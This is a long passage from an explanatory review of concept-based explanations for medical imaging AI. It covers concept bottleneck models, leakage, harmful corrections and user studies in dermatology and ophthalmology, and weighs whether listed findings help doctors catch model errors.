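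When the system misses a disease, there is often no heat map, because there is no positive finding to explain. Chapagai and colleagues tested a convolutional network that detected under 1% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, compared with 42% at the hospital where they had trained it. The network still ranked patients with oedema above most others, but the cut-off from the first hospital did not suit Stanford's X-rays. For nearly all the patients with oedema, a doctor at Stanford would have seen no warning and no heat map to check.

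Heat maps have a better record as a tool for developers. *RoentMod* notes that they have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, but only after experts went through large sets of maps. Many maps are needed because a collarbone highlighted on one X-ray may be a fluke, and a pattern shows only when the same highlight recurs across many X-rays. The people who can see such patterns work for the manufacturer or the hospital's AI team, and they can look for them before any doctor has to rely on the model.

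## How concept-based explanations work and which errors they can show

Unlike a heat map, a concept-based explanation names what the model detected, as a dermatologist would in a referral letter. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of concepts from the image and then computes its diagnosis from those predictions. When the model works as intended, only the listed concepts can affect the diagnosis, so the explanation is faithful by construction.

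### From image to findings to diagnosis

The model has two parts. A detector g turns the image x into a list of concept scores, usually one probability per concept. A predictor f, often just a weighted sum, turns those scores into a diagnosis y, so y = f(g(x)).

Training requires images labelled with the diagnosis and every concept. Developers can train the two parts jointly, penalising both wrong diagnoses and wrong concepts, or train f separately on the true concept labels. Either way, labelling takes a lot of work, since a list of ten concepts means ten extra labels per image. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, so much of what researchers know about these models comes from that collection.

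As an invented example, take a model that separates cutaneous T-cell lymphoma from eczema using three findings, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 1.5 × (well-marked patches) + 1.5 × (fine wrinkling of thinned skin) + 1.0 × (sites shielded from the sun) − 2.0

The probability of lymphoma is 1 / (1 + e^−score), so the model returns "lymphoma" when the score is above zero.

| Findings marked present | Score | Probability of lymphoma | Diagnosis |
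|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | −0.5 | 0.38 | Eczema |
| Patches, shielded sites | 0.5 | 0.62 | Lymphoma |
| Patches, wrinkling | 1.0 | 0.73 | Lymphoma |
| All three | 2.0 | 0.88 | Lymphoma |

Suppose the patient with the rash around the hips does have lymphoma. The model detects only the well-marked patches, so the score is −0.5 and the diagnosis is eczema. The photograph is too close up to show which part of the body it is, but the doctor who took it knows it's the hips, which are usually under clothing. The doctor marks "sites shielded from the sun" as present, the model recomputes the score as 0.5, and the diagnosis changes to lymphoma.

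Researchers call this kind of concept correction an intervention. The model's weights already linked this lymphoma to skin shielded from the sun, so the doctor didn't need to know about that link or propose another diagnosis. The correction also brings in information from outside the model, which Chen and colleagues showed is necessary for detecting its errors.

A second patient with lymphoma has patches on the forearms and the fine wrinkling. The model again detects only the patches and returns "eczema". A dermatologist would mark the wrinkling as present, which would raise the probability of lymphoma to 0.73. The family doctor has never learned to tell this wrinkling from the dry, creased skin of eczema, so they don't notice the model's mistake or correct it.

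### Concepts that developers attach later

Developers can also add concepts to a network they have already trained. To make a concept activation vector for wrinkling, they run images with and without wrinkling through the network and record its internal numbers for each. They then fit a boundary between the two groups. The vector points from the unwrinkled side to the wrinkled side, and a new photograph's wrinkling score is its position along that direction.

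Post-hoc concept bottleneck models fit a new predictor to these scores, so the scores determine the diagnosis. If developers instead keep the original network's diagnosis and display the scores next to it, the scores may not be the reason for the diagnosis, since a network can detect wrinkling without using it. The method also fails without a suitable collection of example images for each concept, as Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025) note in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*.

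A third approach needs no labelled examples. A language model lists findings for each disease, and a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, scores how well the patient's image matches each finding. These scores are often poor. In the same paper's test on dermatoscope images of moles, a detector trained on human labels got 84% of concepts right, while four vision-language models got between 57% and 62%. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) tried the approach on mammograms and lung scans, where it detected the concepts about as well as guessing would.

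The list can also be faulty. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* that machine-written lists can omit clinically important features or include spurious ones. They compared the three approaches on breast ultrasound, on a scale where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 means perfect separation of cancers from benign lumps. The standard concept bottleneck model scored 84.8, the post-hoc version 80.1 and the version without human labels 60.0.

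Their own system scored 94.2, but it computes the diagnosis directly from the image features and predicts the concepts separately. A language model then writes an explanation connecting the two. A doctor who sees "irregular margin" next to "malignant" therefore can't assume that the margin influenced the diagnosis.

### Findings that the model detects wrongly

A wrongly detected concept is the easiest error to see in a concept list, if the doctor can recognise the finding. A family doctor can check where a rash is, how large it is and whether it is scaly, but cannot check the pigment network of a mole.

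Concept-based models often rely on wrong findings even when their diagnosis is right. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that select a few findings, one at a time, until they have enough for a diagnosis. Across five medical image collections, the best existing method relied on at least one wrong finding in 27.1% of its correct diagnoses. The paper's new method, which can abstain on uncertain findings and drops findings that don't affect the result, reduced this to 9.6%. The figure was 46% for a standard concept bottleneck model, even counting only the few concepts with the largest weights.

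These averages allow a rough estimate of how well a wrong finding predicts a wrong diagnosis. With the best existing method, about 35% of explanations contained a wrong finding, and about two thirds of those came with a correct diagnosis. A doctor who rejected the advice whenever a finding was wrong would therefore reject correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. With the new method, about half of the wrong diagnoses came with findings that were all correct, so a doctor who checked the findings would not have caught those errors.

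Correcting a finding and letting the model recompute seems better than rejecting the advice outright, but a true correction can make a right diagnosis wrong. Suppose that, for the patient with lymphoma on the forearms, the model misses the wrinkling and also wrongly marks the forearms as shielded from the sun. The two mistakes roughly cancel, so the score is 0.5 and the model correctly diagnoses lymphoma. If the family doctor sees that the forearms are not shielded and corrects only that finding, the score drops to −0.5 and the diagnosis changes to eczema.

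A dermatologist would have corrected both findings and arrived at 1.0. Non-specialists are more exposed to this problem because they can correct only the mistakes they notice.

### Wrong weights and missing findings

The model may detect every finding correctly and still combine them badly. Suppose that most lymphoma photographs in its training data happened to show arms, so it learned a weight of −1.0 for shielded sites instead of +1.0. When the doctor correctly marks the hips as shielded, the probability of lymphoma falls from 38% to 18%. This drop would alarm a doctor who knows where this lymphoma usually appears, but it would probably reassure one who doesn't.

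Non-specialists are thus unlikely to catch a wrong weight, but they may not have to. In a simple model the weights are the same for every patient, so a dermatologist can inspect them once, before any family doctor uses the system. Detection errors differ from image to image, so no one can check for them in advance.

Expert inspection has its own risks, as Skirzyński and colleagues showed with an artificial task. They generated pictures of two types of robot that differ in their body parts, so they knew which parts mattered and by how much. The model could not detect knees better than chance. The researchers then set the weight on knees to zero, a rule that a developer might plausibly choose. Accuracy before any corrections improved, since the model stopped relying on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept now added only one or two percentage points, compared with about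 eight without the rule, because knees most often needed correcting and correcting them no longer had any effect.

A needed finding may also be missing from the list. The patient with the rash on the hips has had it for a year, which matters. But the invented model has no entry for duration, so a doctor who knows this cannot record it.

In one version of the robot task, the concept list named only the six foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures, although there were ten in all. The researchers then tested the model on robots with unfamiliar feet. Even after they corrected every concept on the list, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. They also tried three more elaborate designs that pass extra image information to the predictor, but none did better than an ordinary network without concepts.

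Concept lists are especially likely to omit findings of rare diseases, because the people who draw them up tend to work from the cases they have, and few of those involve a rare disease. When a rare finding is included, its detector is trained on few examples, and Ma and Gilhuijs caution that such concepts may remain unreliable even when average detection improves.

A doctor who doesn't know the disease won't notice that one of its signs is missing from the explanation, but the explanation sometimes contains a clue. For robots with unfamiliar feet, the correct answer to every question about foot shape was "absent", although every robot has feet. Similarly, if a skin model lists six possible colours for a rash and marks all six absent, any doctor should be suspicious.

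### Leakage

The remaining kind of error undermines the explanation itself. Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond whether the finding is present, and the predictor uses that information. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one measure for hidden information about the diagnosis and another for hidden information about other concepts. In symbols, a score Ĉ leaks information about the diagnosis Y when

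I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of the concept and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Leakage is possible because real detectors output probabilities, not just yes or no. Suppose the invented model gives patches 1.0, shielded sites 0.4 and wrinkling 0.0. The score is 1.5 + 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.1, which means eczema. If a paper ruler is again a spurious cue for lymphoma, joint training may have led the detector to raise the wrinkling probability to 0.2 whenever a ruler is in the picture, because this improved diagnosis during training. The score then becomes 0.2, and the diagnosis changes to lymphoma.

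If the screen shows a finding as present only when its score is above 0.5, the doctor sees the same list both times, with patches present and the other two absent. The ruler determined the diagnosis but doesn't appear in the explanation. A dermatologist would be no better able to notice this than a family doctor. Someone who calculated the sum from the displayed findings would get −0.5, which means eczema, and could tell that something was wrong, but few doctors will do that in clinic.

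Developers can run this check for doctors. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the robot models' concept scores to yes or no. Rounding changes none of the findings, so without leakage it should make little difference to accuracy. A standard model with human-labelled concepts lost no accuracy, but a model whose concepts came from a vision-language model lost 11 percentage points on the affected pictures, nearly as much as the 15 it lost when the researchers put in the true values.

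The team found a similar contrast in melanoma detection on real dermatoscope images. With seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting all of them on the selected images raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With concepts labelled by a vision-language model, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.4% after at most one correction per image and to 60.0% after at most two, then returned to 68.8% when the researchers corrected everything. A doctor who truthfully corrected one or two findings in a system like this would, on average, make its diagnoses worse.

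### The case for allowing some leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some of it is necessary. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a predictor restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate. On this view, it is better to let the missing information through in a controlled way.

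The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts lack (sufficiency) and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes (localisation). To encourage benign leakage, developers can add a training penalty for wrong diagnoses made when all the concepts are set to their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A strict model identified 47.6% of the birds, and a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. The second model detected the concepts about as well as the strict one and still improved when the researcher corrected them. The two models also used the concepts similarly. For a given species, they shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, while two training runs of the strict model shared 4.5.

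This is a strong argument that leakage doesn't have to ruin a model, and it gives developers good reason to prefer the leaky model to the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a strict model with an incomplete list can also explain only part of the task. But the strict model's list accounts for everything the model used, even if its diagnoses are poor. In the leaky model, an error that comes from the 500 unnamed numbers doesn't show in the list. A hospital may reasonably accept this in exchange for much better accuracy, but then it shouldn't rely on the doctor to catch those errors.

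Models that let image information bypass the concepts may also perform badly on poor-quality images. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), researchers mixed the inputs with an equal amount of random noise. One model with such a bypass made very large errors, and it recovered poorly even after they corrected every concept.

### When true corrections do harm

A few months after the defence appeared, its author helped find a gap in it. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that true corrections can make a model's predictions much worse even when the model meets the localisation condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting sufficiency. The predictor may have learned to rely on a particular combination of a mistaken concept score and the unnamed numbers. Correcting the score leaves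 the unnamed numbers unchanged, so the predictor receives a combination that never occurred in training.

The team then corrected bird concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, in models trained with the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. After all 50 corrections, the models' average error was slightly lower than at the start, but in 91.2% of the orders it had risen above its starting level at some point. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes a prediction worse reduced this share to 51.4%. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of the relevant information.

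These percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in average error, however small. With the recommended penalty, the largest increase averaged 0.0054, while a comparable model's error before correction was about 0.74 on the same scale. Corrections can still raise the error for an individual patient by more than they raise the average, as the forearm example shows. Partial correction will also be the usual case, since few doctors will go through 50 findings for each patient.

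Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, question whether reducing the harm of corrections is the right goal. In a simple linear model, a correction changes the score by

(c − q) × w,

where q is the detector's probability, c is the true value and w is the concept's weight. A small weight limits the harm that a correction can do, but it limits the benefit equally. A model that ignored its user completely would cause no harm at all.

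To separate the two effects, Lai and colleagues used three collections of breast ultrasound images with expert labels for six types of finding, such as the shape and margin of a lump. They compared models trained to do well on average after corrections with models trained for the worst case. In all 21 comparisons, starting from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm of corrections but reduced their benefit by more. On one public collection, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073.

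They also rebuilt the bird experiment. The additional penalty reduced the harm of corrections for all 80 concept lists they tried, but it also made the models' probabilities less accurate for all 80, mostly before anyone made a correction. Harm is measured from the uncorrected prediction, so a model can look safer to correct only because its uncorrected predictions are worse.

The 21 comparisons behind the ultrasound result share images and models, so they are not independent confirmations of it. The detectors were also weak. On one collection, always guessing the most common answer would have beaten them on every type of finding. Still, a buyer can probably learn little from a low rate of harmful corrections unless the manufacturer also reports how often corrections help.

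### Why simulated corrections give an upper bound

In nearly all of these studies, a computer program made the corrections by replacing the model's concept values with those in the dataset. Ma and Gilhuijs did this for three cancer imaging tasks and measured the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Task | Before correction | After perfect correction |
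|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| Breast calcifications | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| Lung nodules | 76.4% | 90.3% |

The gain for lung nodules is impressive, but both the "malignant" label and most of the concepts were radiologists' ratings. Giving the model the radiologists' opinion of a nodule's shape and margin probably also gives it part of their opinion on whether the nodule is cancer.

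Ma and Gilhuijs call the exercise an oracle analysis because it assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong. A doctor has to find the wrong concepts among many right ones, know their true values, and leave the right ones unchanged. Failing at any of these usually reduces the benefit, so the simulated gain is best read as an upper bound.

The robot experiments suggest how far a real user might fall short of the gain from perfect corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who judges every concept correctly 80% of the time, and this expert achieved 42% of that gain. A language model that looked at the pictures was also right about 80% of the time overall, but achieved only 11%, because its answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were guesses. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the model's answers for knees alone, their results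 switched places.

Knees play the same role here as wrinkling in the lymphoma example. A family doctor may judge most findings on a list correctly but still be guessing about the one that decides the diagnosis, so testing how many findings the doctor can name would overstate how useful their corrections are.

Making more corrections did not help the simulated expert either. With the complete concept list, the model's accuracy was 84.5% without corrections and 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot. It fell to 86.0% when the expert went through all the concepts on the selected robots, because someone who is wrong one time in five will overwrite many right answers. With perfect corrections, accuracy was about 92% either way. This suggests that a system should direct an imperfect user to the finding most likely to change the diagnosis, instead of asking them to review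 the whole list. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also found that when models were trained on unreliable concept labels, even slight mistakes in the corrections caused a marked further loss of accuracy.

Flawed corrections can exceed this upper bound. When a model depends on leakage, true values can harm its predictions more than false ones, and in a few of the robot tests the language model's flawed corrections did better than perfect ones. For a model with sound concepts, however, the simulations probably overestimate how much any real doctor's corrections would help. The gain of nearly 15 points on the melanoma images came from using the annotating clinicians' own labels as corrections. Another dermatologist would disagree with some of those labels, and a family doctor who can't read a dermatoscope image would often have to guess. Only experiments with human users can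 show how much of the gain would remain.

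## What happened when people used concept-based explanations

Experiments with human users are much rarer than experiments with simulated corrections, and the largest tested members of the public. The studies with doctors are smaller or lack a comparison group, and most of their participants were specialists in the disease or training to be.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, analysed the answers of 705 people in the UK, none of them recruited as doctors. Of these, 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of birds into two species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Each person worked with one of four levels of support:

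- no AI;
- the model's answer alone;
- the answer and six concepts, each marked as detected or not detected;
- the same display, with the option of changing any concept and seeing whether the answer changed.

Each participant judged ten items. For participants who had AI help, the model was right on eight items and wrong on two. The instructions warned that the AI could make mistakes, but participants never learned whether their own answers were correct. The most accurate participants won a small bonus.

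The email task was familiar, since most people have seen plenty of suspicious emails, but its concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were vague. The sparrows were unfamiliar, but their concepts, such as a striped chest or a white throat, were easy to see. When two of the researchers marked the concepts independently, they agreed 90% of the time on the birds and 74% of the time on the emails.

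In the email task, showing the concepts helped people reject the model's wrong answers without making them noticeably more suspicious of its right ones. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. When the model was right, both groups were right about 87% of the time, judging from the overall scores.

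The 68% looks less impressive because the group without AI did about as well on the same emails. Seeing the model's answer without an explanation seems to have led people to repeat its mistakes, and adding the concepts reversed that effect. The result is also fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance and rests on six emails that the model misclassified, of which each person saw two.

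The sparrow task produced different results. Figures marked with a tilde are unpublished and were calculated from the other two columns, so rounding could shift them by four or five points.

| Support | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 74% | ~69% |
| Answer alone | 79% | 85% | ~55% |
| Answer and concepts | 82% | 90% | ~50% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

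Only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better overall than the group without AI. When the results were split by whether the model was right, the only significant gains were on birds it classified correctly. On birds it misclassified, all three AI groups scored lower than the group without AI, though not significantly. The score of the group without AI may also be inflated, because 130 of the 196 people excluded from this task for failing an attention check came from that group, and those who remained may have been unusually careful.

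Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help with tasks that users find difficult, provided that the concepts are easy to identify and users interact with them. That is reasonable advice for raising average accuracy, but the results suggest the opposite for catching errors, because showing the concepts protected people only in the task they already knew something about. Someone who reads a relaxed email and sees that the model detected "time pressure" has grounds to doubt the model, while someone who has just learned what a Savannah sparrow is has much less basis for doubt. The tasks also differed in other ways, including how clear the concepts were, so comparing them can only suggest that familiarity made the difference.

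A family doctor who has never seen cutaneous T-cell lymphoma is closer to the sparrow group. Those participants had help that a doctor might not get. Their instructions showed three photographs of each species, defined each concept and listed which species it pointed to. If doctors behaved the same way, a list of findings would make a doctor new to a disease somewhat more likely to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

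But the participants were members of the public, not doctors, and they had only two answers to choose from and no patient to worry about. The researchers also removed information that the model didn't use, such as the sender's address, from the emails. Doctors usually have a good deal of information that a model doesn't use, including the patient's history, and can use it to notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit. They might therefore catch more errors than the public did, with or without concepts.

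### What people did with the option to correct

Of the people who could change concepts, 36% in the email task and 35% in the sparrow task never did. The others were fairly selective. In the sparrow task, where the concepts were clearly visible, participants changed 5% of the correctly detected concepts and 33% of the wrongly detected ones, leaving two thirds of the model's detection errors uncorrected. In the email task, they changed 9% of the correctly detected concepts and 22% of the wrongly detected ones.

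Changing concepts made no difference to accuracy on the emails. There was little room for improvement, because the model classified about 92% of the test emails correctly when it detected the concepts itself and 93% when the researchers supplied the true concepts. The sparrow model had much more room. It classified 81% of the 59 test photographs correctly on its own and all of them with the true concepts, so all its mistakes came from detecting concepts wrongly. Yet people who could correct the model averaged only 83%, on birds that the model alone classified with 80% accuracy. Real corrections helped much less than simulated ones, as the robot experiments had led one to expect.

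The display may explain part of the gap. It showed each concept as present or absent, but the model's label also depended on how strongly it had detected each one. The display could therefore show all the right concepts for a bird that the model had mislabeled, leaving the user nothing to correct.

Among people who could correct the model's concepts, those who changed at least one scored 86% on the sparrows, significantly more than the 79% of people who saw only the answer. On the birds that the model got wrong, they scored 65%, which was better than the other AI groups but no better than the estimated 69% for people without AI. People who bother to change a concept may also be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole improvement, since leaving out people who never changed a concept made no difference in the email task. That is weak evidence, because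 correcting the email model could hardly have helped even careful participants.

An additional analysis of the sparrow data covered cases where the model gave the right answer but detected some concepts wrongly. People who could see the concepts but not change them were less willing to follow the model's right answer when it came with more detection errors. This pattern disappeared among people who could change the concepts. The difference was small and barely significant, but it has a plausible explanation: someone who corrects a wrong concept may see that the answer stays the same, and so learn that the mistake didn't matter.

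### Dermatology clinicians with correctable concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept corrections with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant looked at ten photographs, each showing either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble melanoma. The model was right on 70% of the photographs. It used 22 concepts, and clinicians could adjust each one with a slider. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

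Seven of the twelve clinicians made a total of 93 changes, and two of them made almost 60 of these. The researchers classed 48 changes as attempts to correct an error and the other 45 as adjustments, in which the clinician was unsure about a concept or was testing how the model would react. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

Clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they changed a concept and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. The first figure is closer to the model's 70% accuracy, and Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that correcting concepts helped clinicians match their trust to the model's reliability.

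This reading is generous. A doctor who agreed with the model on a random 70% of cases would have an agreement rate equal to the model's accuracy without being able to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Clinicians probably also use the sliders when they already disagree with the model, in which case the disagreement caused the corrections.

Overall, the clinicians were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the model's first diagnosis 77.5% of the time. There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who rejected a wrong one arrived at the right one. Together with the model's accuracy, these published averages give a rough estimate that the clinicians accepted about 90% of the model's right diagnoses. They also accepted about half of its wrong ones, even though they had expertise in the field and could inspect and change every concept.

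Clinicians who made changes had an accuracy of 78.6%, against 78.0% for those who made none. This compares seven people with five, so it could have missed a large effect in either direction. No group saw the diagnosis without concepts, and none worked without AI, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped. Clinicians' corrections generally made the concepts more accurate or left them as accurate as before, but the model's recomputed diagnoses mostly did not improve.

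In a companion experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Those who changed concepts agreed with the model more, the reverse of what happened with the clinicians. Furby and colleagues suspect that experts treat the model as a second opinion, while other people follow it when unsure. They call this a concern for any system whose users are not experts in the task.

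### Melanoma with and without the reasons

Two larger dermatology studies measured the effect of the explanation separately from the effect of the AI's diagnosis. In the first, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023), 116 clinicians completed three phases. They were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one nurse consultant specialising in skin cancer screening.

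Each clinician judged the same 15 dermatoscope images of melanomas and harmless moles three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first phase, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with an explanation in the third. The explanation named the findings, for example "thick reticular or branched lines", and outlined where on the mole the model had detected them. The model returned "melanoma" whenever it detected at least two signs of melanoma, so the findings determined the diagnosis.

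| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas the clinician would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Harmless moles the clinician would leave | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |

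The diagnosis raised accuracy by about six points. The explanation added 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

The rows on removal are closer to what happens to patients, since a dermatologist can decide to remove a mole without being sure that it is a melanoma. The AI's diagnosis alone led clinicians to remove many more of the melanomas, but also more harmless moles. Adding an explanation didn't change how many melanomas they removed, and slightly increased the removal of harmless moles.

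When specialists assessing findings from their own field saw explanations, their overall agreement with the model rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, a significant increase. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9. The explanations may have worsened over-reliance or left it about the same, but they are unlikely to have reduced it by more than about a point.

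The paper reports that trust and confidence, which its title refers to, rose by 17.5% and 12.3%. But the average scores rose by only about a quarter of a point each on the ten-point scales. The large percentages probably come from averaging the relative change for each image. For example, if one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25% although the mean score is unchanged. Clinicians became slightly more confident, but not measurably more accurate.

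Participants who said they rarely used a dermatoscope are especially relevant to non-specialists. They had the highest accuracy of any group with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanation was added. Accuracy rose the most among those who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermatoscopy. This pattern would make sense if reading the findings takes skill. But a group that happens to score highest in one phase will tend to score lower in the next by chance alone, and the overall correlation between experience and benefit was weak (0.2). Even the inexperienced participants worked in dermatology, so a family doctor might do even worse.

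The study also shows how hard it is to say whether a finding is wrong. In the first phase, the clinicians chose the findings that justified their own diagnoses. On a scale from 0 (no shared findings) to 1 (identical lists), two clinicians looking at the same image scored 0.28 on average, while a clinician and the model scored 0.27. A dermatologist would disagree with the model's findings about as much as with a colleague's, so this disagreement is a poor warning that the diagnosis is wrong.

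For harmless moles, the most common finding was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used it for most of the moles, and many participants didn't accept it. The label is nearly useless to someone checking the advice, because it means that the mole looks dangerous but doesn't identify any feature that would show it is harmless.

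### The eye-tracking study

Perhaps the clinicians paid little attention to the explanations. In the published version of their paper, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) mention an earlier large study of dermatoscope images in which participants mostly ignored the explanations. In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) recorded where dermatologists looked. Each of the 76 participants diagnosed 16 images with the model's diagnosis alone, then diagnosed the same images at least two weeks later with an explanation added. The study had no phase without AI.

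This time the explanation helped, raising balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant gain. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was unrelated to experience, so the study did not replicate the earlier hint that explanations help experts more.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. Participants had fewer tasks, the model was more accurate, and it showed only the finding it was most confident about, which was more likely to be correct than a full list. Everyone also saw the explanations on their second pass through the images, so practice or greater care could explain part of the gain. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities but cite evidence that dermatologists remember such images poorly.

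To make the model more accurate, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues also gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the findings, and trained the diagnosis partly on images without labelled findings. The diagnosis therefore no longer had to follow from the findings. Of the two systems, only this one had an explanation that improved accuracy, even though its design did not guarantee that the explanation reflected how it reached the diagnosis. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation can help by pointing to something a person can verify. A dermatologist who reads "radial lines at the lesion margin" can check the margin for them, whatever the model relied on, but a family doctor usually can't.

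The paper reports accuracy only for right and wrong advice combined. Among the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker, agreement with the model rose from 342 to 355 of 400 decisions, and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about nine more right answers. If the model gave the same diagnoses both times, these dermatologists accepted about eleven more right diagnoses and two more wrong ones. Their improvement would then have come from following good advice, with no sign that anyone caught more errors. This group's gain was not statistically significant, so it can only suggest how the larger gain arose.

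The eye movements suggest that dermatologists did not simply ignore the explanations. When they agreed with the model, they fixed their gaze on 16.7 points per case with an explanation and 14.2 without one. When they disagreed, they fixed on 22.7 points with an explanation and 19.6 without. These are totals for each case, so the extra looks may have gone to the text, the outlined region or the rest of the mole. Dermatologists also looked at more points when they disagreed with the model than when they agreed, with or without an explanation. A doctor who has no opinion of their own, and so doesn't disagree, might never look that closely.

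### A rare tumour and a 42% gain

The study most relevant to rare diseases is about tumours of the choroid, a layer at the back of the eye. *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that distinguishes melanoma, haemangioma (a benign tumour of blood vessels) and cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Melanomas of this part of the eye occur in about five people per million, and few doctors have much training in diagnosing them.

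HKUST (2026), the Hong Kong university that developed the ConceptCLIP model, lists the need for disease-specific concept labels among the obstacles to wider use of explainable models. Wu and colleagues avoided most of the labelling work by having the language model GPT-4 extract findings from the existing imaging reports of 97 patients. Two senior ophthalmologists then checked the list, and the final version had 103 findings.

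The abstract states that the model "boosts the diagnostic accuracy of physicians by 42%". The physicians were eight ophthalmologists at one Beijing hospital, six of them residents and two of them senior specialists in these tumours. They diagnosed patients with and without the model, two months apart. When they used the model, they saw the ten highest-scoring findings and could adjust the scores.

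The 42% is the relative increase in the six residents' F1 score, not their accuracy. F1 combines how many cases of each tumour a doctor finds with how often the doctor is right when naming that tumour. The residents' F1 rose from 38.5% to 54.7%, while their accuracy rose 13.6 percentage points, from 51.9% to 65.5%. The two specialists were right 91.4% of the time with or without the model.

A gain of 13.6 points would still be large, and the residents are the closest these studies come to non-specialists facing a rare disease. But the study compared concept-based help with no help. No group saw the model's diagnosis alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from having an accurate model. The melanoma study is a reason for caution, because the diagnosis alone produced nearly all of the improvement there.

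Even with the model's help, the residents may have been slightly less accurate than someone who always answered "melanoma". The held-out test set contained 58 patients, 39 of whom had melanoma, so that answer would have been right 67% of the time if these were the patients the doctors judged. The rise in F1 is better evidence that the residents learned to distinguish the tumours, since always giving the same answer scores badly on that measure. Even so, their F1 of 54.7% was far below the 91.0% that the model achieved alone.

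The results don't separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, and a model this good would make only a handful of errors on a test set of that size. The findings on the screen were much less reliable than the diagnosis. Only about 54% of the ten highest-scoring findings matched those ophthalmologists had recorded for the patient. A resident checking the model would therefore have faced several doubtful findings in a typical case, nearly always beside a correct diagnosis. Wu and colleagues suggest that the concepts could help junior doctors, who may lack experience in identifying findings and risk relying too much on AI. Residents did better with the system, but the study didn't test whether they relied on it too much.

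### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned non-specialist doctors to receive wrong advice with or without concepts. Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resistance to wrong advice from 55% to 68%, about the size of the effect in the email task, it would need roughly 215 decisions in each group where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. If doctors' first answers were right only 11.5% of the time, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, each group would need nearly 1,900 cases of wrong advice, or about 470 doctors judging four such cases each. The true number would be higher because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

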